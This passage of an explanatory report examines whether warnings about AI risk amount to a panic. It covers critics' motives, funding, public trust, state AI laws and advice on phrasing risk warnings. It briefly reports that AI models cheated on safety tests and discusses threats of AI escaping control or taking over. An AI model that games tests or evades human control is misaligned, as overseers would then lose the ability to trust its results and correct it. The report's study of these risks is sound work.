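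Republicans in Congress were more likely to suspect that companies were warning about AI for financial gain. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, saw "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to protect their dominance, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Senator Rick Scott said that when he was governor of Florida, businesses that asked for regulation really wanted to avoid competition. Senator Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would sell later. Representative Troy Downing asked why executives who were so worried did not stop work at their own companies, according to Prior's *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026).

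Conservative commentators described a manufactured panic. Thorne (2026), in *The Birth of a Panic*, asked whether someone had orchestrated the reaction to Coxon and quoted the physicist Andrew Côté's claim that nearly every recent moral panic was "a politically funded operation". Hammer (2026), in *A.I. moral panic demands leadership, not pandering*, accused industry leaders of fanning a moral panic about their own product.

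These critics disagree about how regulation would affect companies. Cruz thinks it would protect the big companies' profits, whereas Trump asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their businesses. A particular rule could have either effect, depending on what it required, but could hardly have both.

### Is it a cult?

Many of the early warnings about AI came from the rationalists, a community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on clear thinking. The word "cult" fits a few groups on the edge of this community. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), by Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, examines several small groups within the community that went badly wrong. One of them, the Zizians, has been linked to several killings. Brennan thought this happened partly because people in these groups believed the fate of the world depended on them.

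It does not fit the much larger number of researchers who now share the concern. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most of those invited did not reply, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. Even so, more than a thousand specialists gave that answer, most of whom have no connection to Yudkowsky's community.

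Specialists in AI safety also disagree about basic questions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 of them. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but the interviewer found more opposition to such views than expected. The sample is small, and members of a sect also disagree with one another, though they seldom dispute its central doctrine with an outsider.

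A milder version of the charge, that people who work together and share friends can frighten one another, is more convincing. The engineer Bryan Cantrill called his reply to Coxon "The contagion of fear" (Willison, 2026). Coxon's colleagues were not giving independent opinions when they said he was right, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

### Marketing and market power

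Critics on the left, including Luccioni and LaCroix, also make the marketing charge. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953 tobacco executives met in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead draw attention away from documented harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, by talking about future catastrophes. Elon Musk and other executives backed the call for a pause in March 2023, but none observed it. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised its voluntary rules. A few months later she pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

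This sequence is suggestive, but it does not show that the warning caused the retreat. The theory also does not easily explain why Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Kayser-Bril observes that the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors, which suggests that frightening people is not an obvious way to sell a product, although it may impress investors.

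The critics' best evidence is how companies behaved when lawmakers took the warnings seriously. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill on safety testing, and in 2025 Altman told Cruz's committee that making companies get approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. Anthropic, by contrast, concluded that the California bill, once amended, would probably do more good than harm, so people can reasonably trust one company's warnings less than another's.

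Cruz is right that regulation can shut out competitors. In a hypothetical case where every developer must pay $5 million a year for audits, the expense would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 50% for a start-up that takes in $10 million. But lawmakers can exempt small companies. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, the most capable models, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anyone who suspects that a proposed rule is a bid for market dominance can check who would have to comply with it.

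Downing's question has a reasonable answer too. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff to rivals that carry on, so an executive may sincerely want a slowdown but want the government to impose it on everyone. This reasoning also lets the company keep earning money while it waits.

### Who paid for the alarm?

Thorne infers orchestration from how quickly Coxon's warning spread and from the legislation "waiting in the wings" when such scares arrive. The ordinary explanation for the legislation is that politicians often keep a bill ready until some event makes it urgent. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced their bill to evaluate advanced AI in September 2025, a year before Coxon resigned. Thorne's list of manufactured scares also includes Covid, climate change and "affordability", and the same reasoning could be used to find a secret campaign behind almost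 any widely shared worry.

Donors have paid for a lot of work on AI risk. Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety through their foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Some of the money supported fellowships that placed technology specialists in congressional offices. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so critics have fair reason to ask questions.

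The other side has plenty of money too. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political committee that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state laws on AI. Everything-PR's *AI PACs Have a Comms Problem* (2026) reports that AI committees spent over $23 million in a single congressional primary. Money like this affects which arguments people hear, but it does not show that anyone paid Coxon to resign or that his colleagues lied when they agreed with him.

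### People with and without a stake

Amodei and Altman run companies whose value depends on what people believe about AI, and Hubinger works for one of them. Coxon, by contrast, said he had left two months before his stock options would have vested (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). If his account is true, the warning cost him money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio has spent most of his career at a university.

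Experts who warn about AI all have interests, since even academics want grants and attention, but so do people who dismiss the danger. When Trump told a technology conference by phone that "the robots will not be taking over", he was speaking to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on.

As with Thiel, a financial motive is a reason to check a claim but does not make it false. Tobacco executives had an obvious motive to deny that smoking caused cancer, but it still took studies of smokers to prove them wrong. Outsiders can collect similar evidence about AI. The British AI Security Institute, for example, found that every model it checked for cheating had cheated, and people can accept that result without trusting Amodei.

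### Surveys of trust

No survey seems to have measured trust in the researchers who warn about AI separately from trust in other AI scientists. The best study of AI scientists as a whole, *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), used a representative panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, it covered credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit. AI scientists scored worse overall than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because people thought AI research was having unintended consequences.

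Some people in the industry blame the warnings for distrust of the field. Another letter from DeepLearning.AI, *Why people don't trust AI and what to do about it*, claims that "hype about AI's danger has done real damage to trust in our field". That is possible, but the deepfakes and false answers that the letter mentions could also have reduced trust. And someone who thinks AI research is reckless may trust a researcher more for criticising it.

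Walter and colleagues also found that political ideology predicted people's views of climate scientists much better than their views of AI scientists. A national survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue, although Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Both surveys came before Trump listed AI alongside climate change as a hoax. If Republican voters follow him, a repeat of either survey should show a wider partisan gap.

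AI experts as a group are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. *Most Americans don't trust AI* describes a Pew Research Center survey in which about three-quarters of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Experts who warn about AI are therefore closer to public opinion than many of their colleagues. Majorities in the survey also distrusted both government and private companies to regulate AI.

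In a poll reported by mythos.one, Americans trusted the federal government even less than AI companies to use AI responsibly. The share who trusted the companies was 14 points lower than the share who did not, and for the government the gap was 28 points. About a quarter of respondents to September's *Politico* poll believed the marketing charge, though far more saw a real chance of disaster.

Any future fall in trust in experts who warn about AI would need careful interpretation, because trust in scientists in general may be falling. A long-running British survey found that people viewed scientists less positively than before the pandemic, though still mostly favourably, according to Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* (2026).

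### Who gets asked for advice

Governments and lawmakers have continued to consult these experts. Bengio and Amodei testified in July 2023 before the Senate subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley. Bengio then became chair of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by experts whom about thirty countries helped nominate. In 2024 the Biden administration put Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had said there was a substantial chance of catastrophe, in charge of safety at its new AI Safety Institute. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in physics that year and used the attention to repeat his warnings.

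The change of president in 2025 affected the standing of experts who warn about AI more than any change in the evidence did. The new administration removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, and Trump relied on his AI adviser David Sacks, who regarded the warnings as a campaign.

Lawmakers became more willing to regulate AI after Coxon's resignation, according to *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the warnings had revived several bills with sponsors from both parties, including one requiring a "kill switch" that a person could operate. More than a dozen Republicans broke with Trump, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis said "It's not a hoax" and told doubters to look at what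 Anthropic and other companies had seen.

Attention did not quickly lead to legislation. The House recessed until after the November election, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) predicted that Congress would at most pass a weak measure on electricity costs before the vote. It is also hard to say how much of the attention the experts caused. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that the recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts", so they were relying on incidents as well as on expert authority.

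### Does advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

Many scientists worry that they will lose the public's trust if they recommend policies. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2017. They showed 1,235 Americans a biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six statements in which he reported a finding, described a risk, discussed the pros and cons of policies, called for action in general, recommended limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, or recommended building more nuclear power plants. People found him less credible when he recommended nuclear power and about equally credible in the other five cases. None of the statements changed trust in climate scientists as a group.

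*Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, reviews this evidence and points out that a scientist who campaigns may keep the public's trust but lose the respect of colleagues, who judge whether the work is still objective. Psychologists who supported laws against violent video games faced this problem when other psychologists publicly challenged them.

Taking a side in party politics is riskier than recommending a policy. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In a later experiment with 4,260 people, Floyd Zhang found that Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted the journal much less and were less willing to read its articles on Covid. Some people distrust any scientist who seems political. In *They never appear on TV*, a survey in Germany and South Africa, one respondent said they trusted only scientists who were "NEVER associated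 with politics or politicians".

Scientists can also lose credibility by failing to follow their own advice. Shahzeen Attari and colleagues found in 2016 that people trusted climate researchers less after learning that the researchers themselves used a lot of energy. Rick Scott made a similar complaint about AI executives, that someone with a family "shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family".

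No comparable experiment on AI researchers seems to exist. If the climate results carry over, recommending independent audits should do little damage to a researcher's standing, since most Americans want stronger oversight. Demanding a total ban may damage it more. Researchers who work for the company they are warning about may also be trusted less, though they have knowledge that outsiders lack.

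### Did the experts cry wolf?

False alarms can do lasting damage. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that more people died in tornadoes in parts of America where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false, presumably because residents had stopped taking shelter.

AI researchers have raised some false alarms. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better than radiologists within five or ten years. Hospitals still needed radiologists ten years later.

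People have more often underestimated the speed of AI progress than overestimated it, though. Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026. Superforecasters, who forecast to a professional standard, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but it had reached 94% by September.

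Todd cofounded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But anyone can check the revenue and the test scores, which count against the charge that executives made up the technology's power to sell it.

Experts who warn about AI have earned some trust about where the technology is going, but they have no comparable record on catastrophe. Their record on the technology is much weaker evidence about extinction, since a person can be right that AI will soon do advanced mathematics and wrong that it will escape human control. A senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at about 10%, and nobody can check that forecast yet. Even if humanity survives the decade, that will not prove the forecast wrong, because a 10% chance of extinction leaves a 90% chance of survival.

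### Blame for other people's violence

Critics have also used violence by opponents of AI to discredit people who condemned it. In April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, condemned the attack, but some commentators blamed it on talk of extinction. Critics quote Yudkowsky's sentence about destroying a data centre by airstrike as if he were urging people to commit violence. He was describing how governments should enforce an international agreement, and he has said that violence by individuals would be wrong and useless.

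Frightening warnings may well influence an unstable person, and the people who give them can't ignore that. But an attacker's crime is not evidence about whether the danger is real, and a researcher who opposes violence is not responsible for it just because they share the attacker's fear. Attackers also don't always see researchers as allies, as the vandalism at Bengio's institute, Mila, showed.

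## Have religious or conspiratorial fears shaped AI laws?

At least a dozen American states have banned employers from forcing workers to have microchips implanted, and some legislators who proposed such bans said they feared the mark of the beast. These bans are the closest precedent for AI laws with religious support, because they also dealt with a misuse of technology that had barely begun.

### Microchips and the mark

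The chip is about the size of a grain of rice and holds a number that a scanner can read. American regulators cleared one brand, VeriChip, for medical use in 2004, so that hospitals could look up a patient's records. In 2006 an Ohio security firm, CityWatcher.com, asked some employees to have chips implanted that would open certain rooms. Only two got the implants before the firm dropped the scheme, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *California could be 3rd state to ban forced RFID implants* (2007). Wisconsin passed the first ban on forced implants in 2006, and North Dakota followed in 2007. Legislators admitted they were acting before there was much of a problem, and industry spokespeople called the regulation "scare tactics".

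Religious arguments drew attention in 2010, when Mark Cole, a Republican in Virginia's House of Delegates, proposed a bill to stop employers and insurers from requiring microchip implants. He cited both privacy and Revelation's prophecy of the mark of the beast. "Some people think these computer chips might be that mark," he said, as quoted in Southern Poverty Law Center's *Microchip Implantation Feared as Sign of End Times* (2010). The House passed the bill by 88 votes to 9. Popular Science's *Virginia Legislators Outlaw Involuntary Implantation of Microchips* (2010) presumed that most of the 88 were thinking of privacy. Its headline was premature, because the bill died in a Senate subcommittee. Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 53* (2010) covered any "identification/tracking device or mark". The word "mark" may echo Revelation, or it may just cover tattoos and bar codes.

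In Tennessee, Representative Susan Lynn also linked the chips to the mark of the beast, but she told a House subcommittee about the numbers the Nazis tattooed on prisoners and argued that forced marking violated civil rights. Some opponents believed a conspiracy theory that VeriChip's maker, perhaps together with the government, would find a way to put a chip in every American, as CBS News' *Microchip Implants Spur "Mark of the Beast" Bans in 2 States* reported. A woman told a committee in Georgia that Defense Department researchers had implanted a chip in her. The committee then approved the bill, though its members may not have believed her, according to *State Legislatures Working on Anti-Microchip-Implant Legislation* (2010), a post on the legal humour blog Lowering the Bar. The bill, Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 235*, made forced implantation a misdemeanour, let victims sue and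 allowed only physicians to implant chips in volunteers.

The case for the most recent ban on employer-mandated microchipping was entirely secular. Brianna Thomas, the Democrat who wrote the law that Washington State passed in March 2026, argued that employers could use implants to follow workers home. LexisNexis' *Washington Joins States Limiting Employer-Mandated Worker Microchipping* (2026) reports that legislative staff noted that mandatory chipping "has not yet occurred in Washington". Alabama and Nevada treat forced implantation as a felony, although the best-known American case of workplace chipping, at a Wisconsin company in 2017, involved 41 volunteers.

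One way to judge whether a belief shaped a law is to ask whether the text would be different if nobody had held the belief. Idaho's ritual abuse law would be different, since its list of crimes follows the stories of alleged survivors. The implant bans would read the same, because a rule against employers putting chips in workers' arms makes sense even to people who have never read Revelation. Fear of the beast only added to the bans' supporters. Hardly any employer wanted to implant chips, so the bans have imposed little burden and have not yet protected many people.

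### Five marks of panic legislation

The laws that came out of earlier panics tend to share five features:

- a triggering event, such as a murder;
- unusual speed, so that nobody has time to try a milder remedy;
- a named enemy;
- thin evidence that the harm is real or that the law would reduce it;
- no provision for review, such as a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators renew it.

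Idaho's law has all five. Britain's 1984 video law lacks only a single triggering event. California's video games law, passed six years after Columbine, clearly has only the last two.

These marks describe how legislators made a law, and a sound law can have several of them. Governments often tighten aviation rules soon after a crash, and with good reason. Most ordinary statutes have no expiry date either, so the absence of one says little by itself. Thin evidence should count for most, because it comes closest to disproportion. With those cautions, the main AI measures of December 2026 compare as follows:

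| Measure | Triggering event | Unusual speed | Named enemy | Thin evidence | No review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI personhood bills | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot laws for children | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
| Data centre pauses | No | In Texas | Yes | Varies | Mostly temporary |
| Frontier AI laws | No | No | No | Partly | Not in California |

### Can a machine be a person?

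A legal person can own property, make contracts and be sued. Companies are legal persons, though nobody thinks they are conscious. Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) passed laws to keep AI from gaining this status, and legislators in at least six other states have introduced similar bills.

Some of these measures were hardly about AI. Utah's law also denies personhood to land, plants and bodies of water, Fox News reported. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion essay in The Regulatory Review by Tony Rost, head of the advocacy group The Harder Problem, found that bills in Washington State, South Carolina and Missouri share a list of 11 excluded categories and use definitions copied from Utah. Washington's bill came three months after voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to a river. Its sponsor, Hunter Abell, called it a response to "a radical,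 anti-development agenda", referring to environmental campaigners. AI was one item on the bill's list, which also included weather and astronomical objects.

Of these measures, Ohio's House Bill 469 has the clearest religious argument behind it. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, says that people are made in the image of God, or "imago dei", and that a synthetic intelligence never can be, however well developed. According to Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), he wants to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient". He also has the practical aim of stopping people from escaping blame by saying that the AI did it. The bill would make users or developers answer for harm that an AI system causes. It would also bar AI from marrying, owning property or holding a leadership position in a business, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker,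 2025), written for the legislature.

The liability rule would read the same without the theology. Companies have already tried the excuse that Claggett wants to prevent. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it had given a customer about fares. The tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay, which suggests that existing law may already deal with the excuse.

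Claggett's belief does seem to have influenced the declaration that AI is non-sentient, however. The declaration adds nothing to the liability rule. Legal personhood doesn't depend on the ability to feel, since companies have it and dogs don't, so Ohio could make developers pay for accidents without ruling on what machines can experience. Missouri's *HB 1746* makes a similar declaration, but the Ohio sponsor's religious motive is not enough reason to assume one there.

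The other arguments on record are mostly secular. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, as saying that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026), Maynard appealed to "basic human dignity", a phrase that both religious and secular people use. No witness at Ohio's three hearings represented a church or religious organisation, according to the witness lists in the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation*. The Alliance for Secure AI supported the liability rule. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the definition of AI was too broad and that the bill posed "an existential risk" to developers. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University, who otherwise liked the bill, also thought the definition too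 broad and pointed out that it would cover spellcheckers.

Rost objects mainly that none of these measures has a sunset clause or any procedure for scientific review. In a survey he cites, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25% to 30% that AI would have some form of inner experience within ten years. He suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. Rost exaggerates when he writes that the laws close the question permanently, since any legislature can repeal its own statute. But legislators rarely revisit a law without a reason, and adding a review date would take almost no effort.

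Fear of people marrying machines helped draw attention to a reasonable liability rule in Ohio, but it also led late-night television shows to mock the bill. In the states that copied Utah's list, a dispute over the rights of rivers replaced any serious discussion of AI.

### Chatbots and children

Laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a relationship with the user, have the clearest triggering events. Governor Kathy Hochul, who was running for re-election, said when she signed New York's law on 28 October 2026 that there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*). Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon had passed chatbot laws earlier that year.

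New York's law bans a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18. The chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions or that it has an actual relationship with the child. The law also forbids sexually explicit messages, flattery and encouragement to keep secrets. From 1 January 2027 the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks these rules, and a court could shut the chatbot down (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Providers must check users' ages by several methods, at least one of which must not require government identification, and then delete the age data (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

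The evidence is strong enough to justify only some of these rules. Eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm to children, adding to the lawsuits by bereaved families. Most of these cases are still undecided, but a ban on encouraging self-harm needs little proof, because such encouragement has no benefit to weigh against the danger. The case against flattery is weaker. A homework program that praises a mediocre essay might break the law, and nobody has shown that such praise hurts children. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told Levy that the law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". California's video game law was similarly vague about "deviant" interests, which Justice Alito thought was enough to make it invalid.

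California took a different approach in September with a law that requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show what they did about those risks and submit to an independent audit. The audits will check whether companies obey the law, not whether children are better off, but the risk assessments could provide some of the evidence now missing.

Hochul cited tragic incidents in arguing for New York's law, and Maynard cited parental rights in arguing for a similar bill in Oklahoma. Neither argument was religious or conspiratorial. Levy notes that New York acted amid growing warnings about the existential risks of AI. If those warnings helped the bill pass, it benefited from fear of a danger other than the one it addresses, though parts of the law are well founded.

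### Prayer meetings and power supplies

Religious language is most prominent in the campaign against data centres. At a zoning meeting in Granbury, Texas, in April 2026, Matt Long asked the city council whether dealing with Google, Meta and Amazon was closer to a covenant with God or to "making a deal with the devil". Long, who sits on the county's development commission, finds warnings about such technology in the books of Daniel and Revelation. He expects governments to use it to track where people go and what they spend, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). He has held prayer meetings at home, and another resident asked a Facebook group to pray against the data centres.

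Many believers oppose data centres for reasons unrelated to the apocalypse. Becca Edwards of Texas Impact, an interfaith group, says that caring for creation includes protecting water and energy. Clayton Tucker, a Catholic who ran for state agriculture commissioner, compares data centres to the apple in Eden but says their water use caught his attention. Wayne Christian, a Republican official, also draws on his faith, but to support the projects, arguing that Christians have long embraced inventions such as the printing press.

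Governor Greg Abbott cited electricity, water and taxes when he restricted new data centres in Texas. In August he ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the Texas grid and paused approvals to power up new large ones. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency not to issue them permits until the reviews were complete. The religious campaign may have added to the pressure on him, but 44% of registered Republicans in Texas and 71% of Democrats already opposed data centres in June.

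Abbott lost the election on 3 November. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that ten days later his office told the agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and that permits had resumed by 16 November. Gina Hinojosa, who won the election, had called the pause a "scam" and predicted that Abbott would lift it right after the vote. The pause also left in place the 20-year tax exemption for data centres, which Abbott had signed in 2015 and had said in June must end. In Texas, popular fear led to a temporary pause on permits but no lasting law.

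New York's fear of data centres has led to a more durable measure. On 14 July, when the state had four very large data centres and applications for 39 more, Hochul ordered the first statewide pause. She said it would last up to a year while officials wrote rules to protect the grid and the water supply, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. The order itself does not include that limit, according to Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). A bill with stricter rules was on its way to her desk at the start of December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

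Maine's legislature passed a bill that would have barred new data centres of 20 megawatts or more until 1 November 2027, to give officials time to consider policy (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. She wrote that a moratorium was "appropriate" but objected that the bill made no exception for a popular project in the town of Jay (Budion, *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban*, 2026). By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton, *Coming to a county near you*, 2026).

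Some of the sharpest criticism comes from another Christian. Johnson (2026), in *Data Centers, Demons, and the De-Churching of America*, describes a "growing panic" and compares the public hearings to Pentecostal revivals, where the crowd testifies and treats officials as heretics. He thinks the protesters are mostly people without a church who have lost confidence in God's providence. Some hearings do sound like revivals, but his explanation fits poorly with Long's prayer meetings or with Tucker's campaign, which held many of its meetings in churches. The people Johnson describes also complain about water pollution and electricity bills, which officials can check regardless of the crowd's mood.

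### The frontier laws

Three states have passed laws about catastrophic AI risks, such as AI helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require the largest developers to publish how they manage these risks and to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements and adds an independent audit of whether companies follow their own policies.

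None of these laws came from the alarm of September 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed the last of the three, in Illinois, on 6 July, two months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. California did not rush its law either. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report came out the following June, and he signed SB 53 that September. The law also requires a state agency to recommend updates every year as the technology changes.

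No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these laws describe, so the evidence is limited in that respect. But the laws mostly require companies to provide information that would show whether the danger is growing, and companies can do this at modest cost. Congress similarly encouraged companies to share what they knew about their Y2K repairs.

Officials gave secular reasons for these laws. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that, before signing the Illinois bill, Pritzker said Congress and the president had failed to act because many of them were "captive to special interests". He was harshly describing lobbying, which happens in the open, and was not alleging a secret plan. A witness at some hearing may well have quoted Revelation, but the laws' duties to publish, report and submit to audits show no sign of it.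 Steve Bannon and some evangelical leaders have asked for a ban on superintelligence, but none of the three laws includes one.

### Does calling it a panic stop a law?

Opponents of state AI laws have tried to get the federal government to override them, which lawyers call pre-emption. The US Senate dropped a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill in July 2025. Claggett, one of the state legislators worried about further attempts, said that AI would be used "detrimentally against our people", according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Ohio legislators slam latest federal threat to curtail state AI laws*. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal grants. The order made exceptions for laws that protect children, which may help explain why chatbot bills have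 done so well.

Trump's stated reasons for the order were competition with China and the burden of differing state rules on an industry that drives the economy. Nine months later, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Critics such as Grady and Castro had been calling fears about AI a panic since 2023. This criticism may have made pre-emption more attractive to people who already wanted it for commercial reasons, but its separate effect is very hard to measure.

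The order has had mixed results. High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that Florida, Utah and Oklahoma held back, while Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and California carried on regulating, and that legislators across the country introduced more AI bills than the year before. By June the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money. All three of Maynard's bills in Oklahoma stalled in the state Senate, including the personhood bill, which the House had passed 94 to 2. Maynard did not blame the order, because he thought his bills complied with it, and he said that a lot of bills got stuck that year.

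The best-known defeat of an AI safety bill was Newsom's 2024 veto of the stricter California bill. Many of the bill's critics had been calling its supporters doomsayers. In his veto message, Newsom took the danger seriously and objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He may have had other reasons, but the message gives no evidence that he vetoed the bill because its supporters were accused of panic.

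Ridicule may be more effective against a bill whose sponsor has talked about the apocalypse. Critics called Cole's implant bill in Virginia a "sideshow" that distracted from more pressing concerns, and it died within weeks of the House vote. Sixteen years later, Washington State passed much the same rule for employers after Thomas argued for it as a matter of workers' privacy. The two legislatures differ in too many ways for the comparison to be a proper test, and nobody has shown that Cole's talk of the mark of the beast lost him any votes. But it gave his opponents an easy way to dismiss the bill without discussing whether an employer should be allowed to implant a chip.

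## How can AI risk be communicated without feeding a panic?

A warning about AI is harder to dismiss when listeners can check it. For that they need to know five things:

- which AI systems the speaker means;
- what harm those systems might do;
- how likely the harm is;
- by what date;
- what evidence would change the speaker's mind.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei clearly defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks at anything a person can do through a computer, and can run as millions of copies. He is vaguer about dates, saying that such AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" or considerably further off, which no outcome would prove wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, put the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2027 at less than 10%,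 a forecast that people can compare with events. He also worried that Amodei had spoken less carefully elsewhere, and that people would accuse Amodei of a stupid prediction if 2027 passed without powerful AI.

Dhami and Mandel report in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that speakers generally prefer words such as "likely" to numbers, but the words are too imprecise for fine distinctions. If a researcher calls a disaster "a real possibility", one listener may take that to mean 5% and another 40%. A speaker should also be able to say what evidence against the danger would look like. The legal and security website Lawfare quotes Amodei's own rule that an honest search for danger "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

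### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose a worried speaker says:

> AI is the beast of Revelation, and it will soon destroy us all.

The first change is to name the system.

> AI agents that work for days without supervision will soon destroy us all.

The revised warning leaves out "the beast" because no test could show whether a program is one, and because listeners who don't believe the prophecy would stop listening at that point. It also leaves out "AI", since that term covers spellcheckers and weather models too. The harm comes next.

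> AI agents that work for days without supervision will soon cut off electricity or water to at least 100,000 people for a day, though nobody told them to.

Everyone would know if this had happened. Nobody would be left to check a prediction of extinction, so it helps to predict a smaller event that ought to come first if the larger fear is right. But the speaker has now left out the thing they fear most, and honesty requires putting it back. "Will soon" also has to go, because it turns a fear into a certainty and sets no deadline. The full version adds a probability, a date, some evidence, a condition for changing the estimate and something to do:

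> I think there is about a 10% chance (my range is 5% to 20%) that by the end of 2028, unsupervised AI agents will cut off electricity or water to at least 100,000 people for a day without anyone telling them to. In tests published in December 2026, the best agent cheated in fewer than 1% of runs and the worst in more than 60%. If independent testers find next year that every leading agent cheats in fewer than 1% of runs, I will halve my estimate. I also think there is perhaps a 2% chance that later systems will escape our control and kill most of us, though I am much less sure of this number. I hope you will ask your representative to require an outside audit before any company connects such agents to a power or water system.

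The test results come from Gray Swan, and the forecasts are invented for the example. The new version is much longer and duller than the original. Reporters will quote one sentence at most, so the first sentence gives the system, the harm, the probability and the date.

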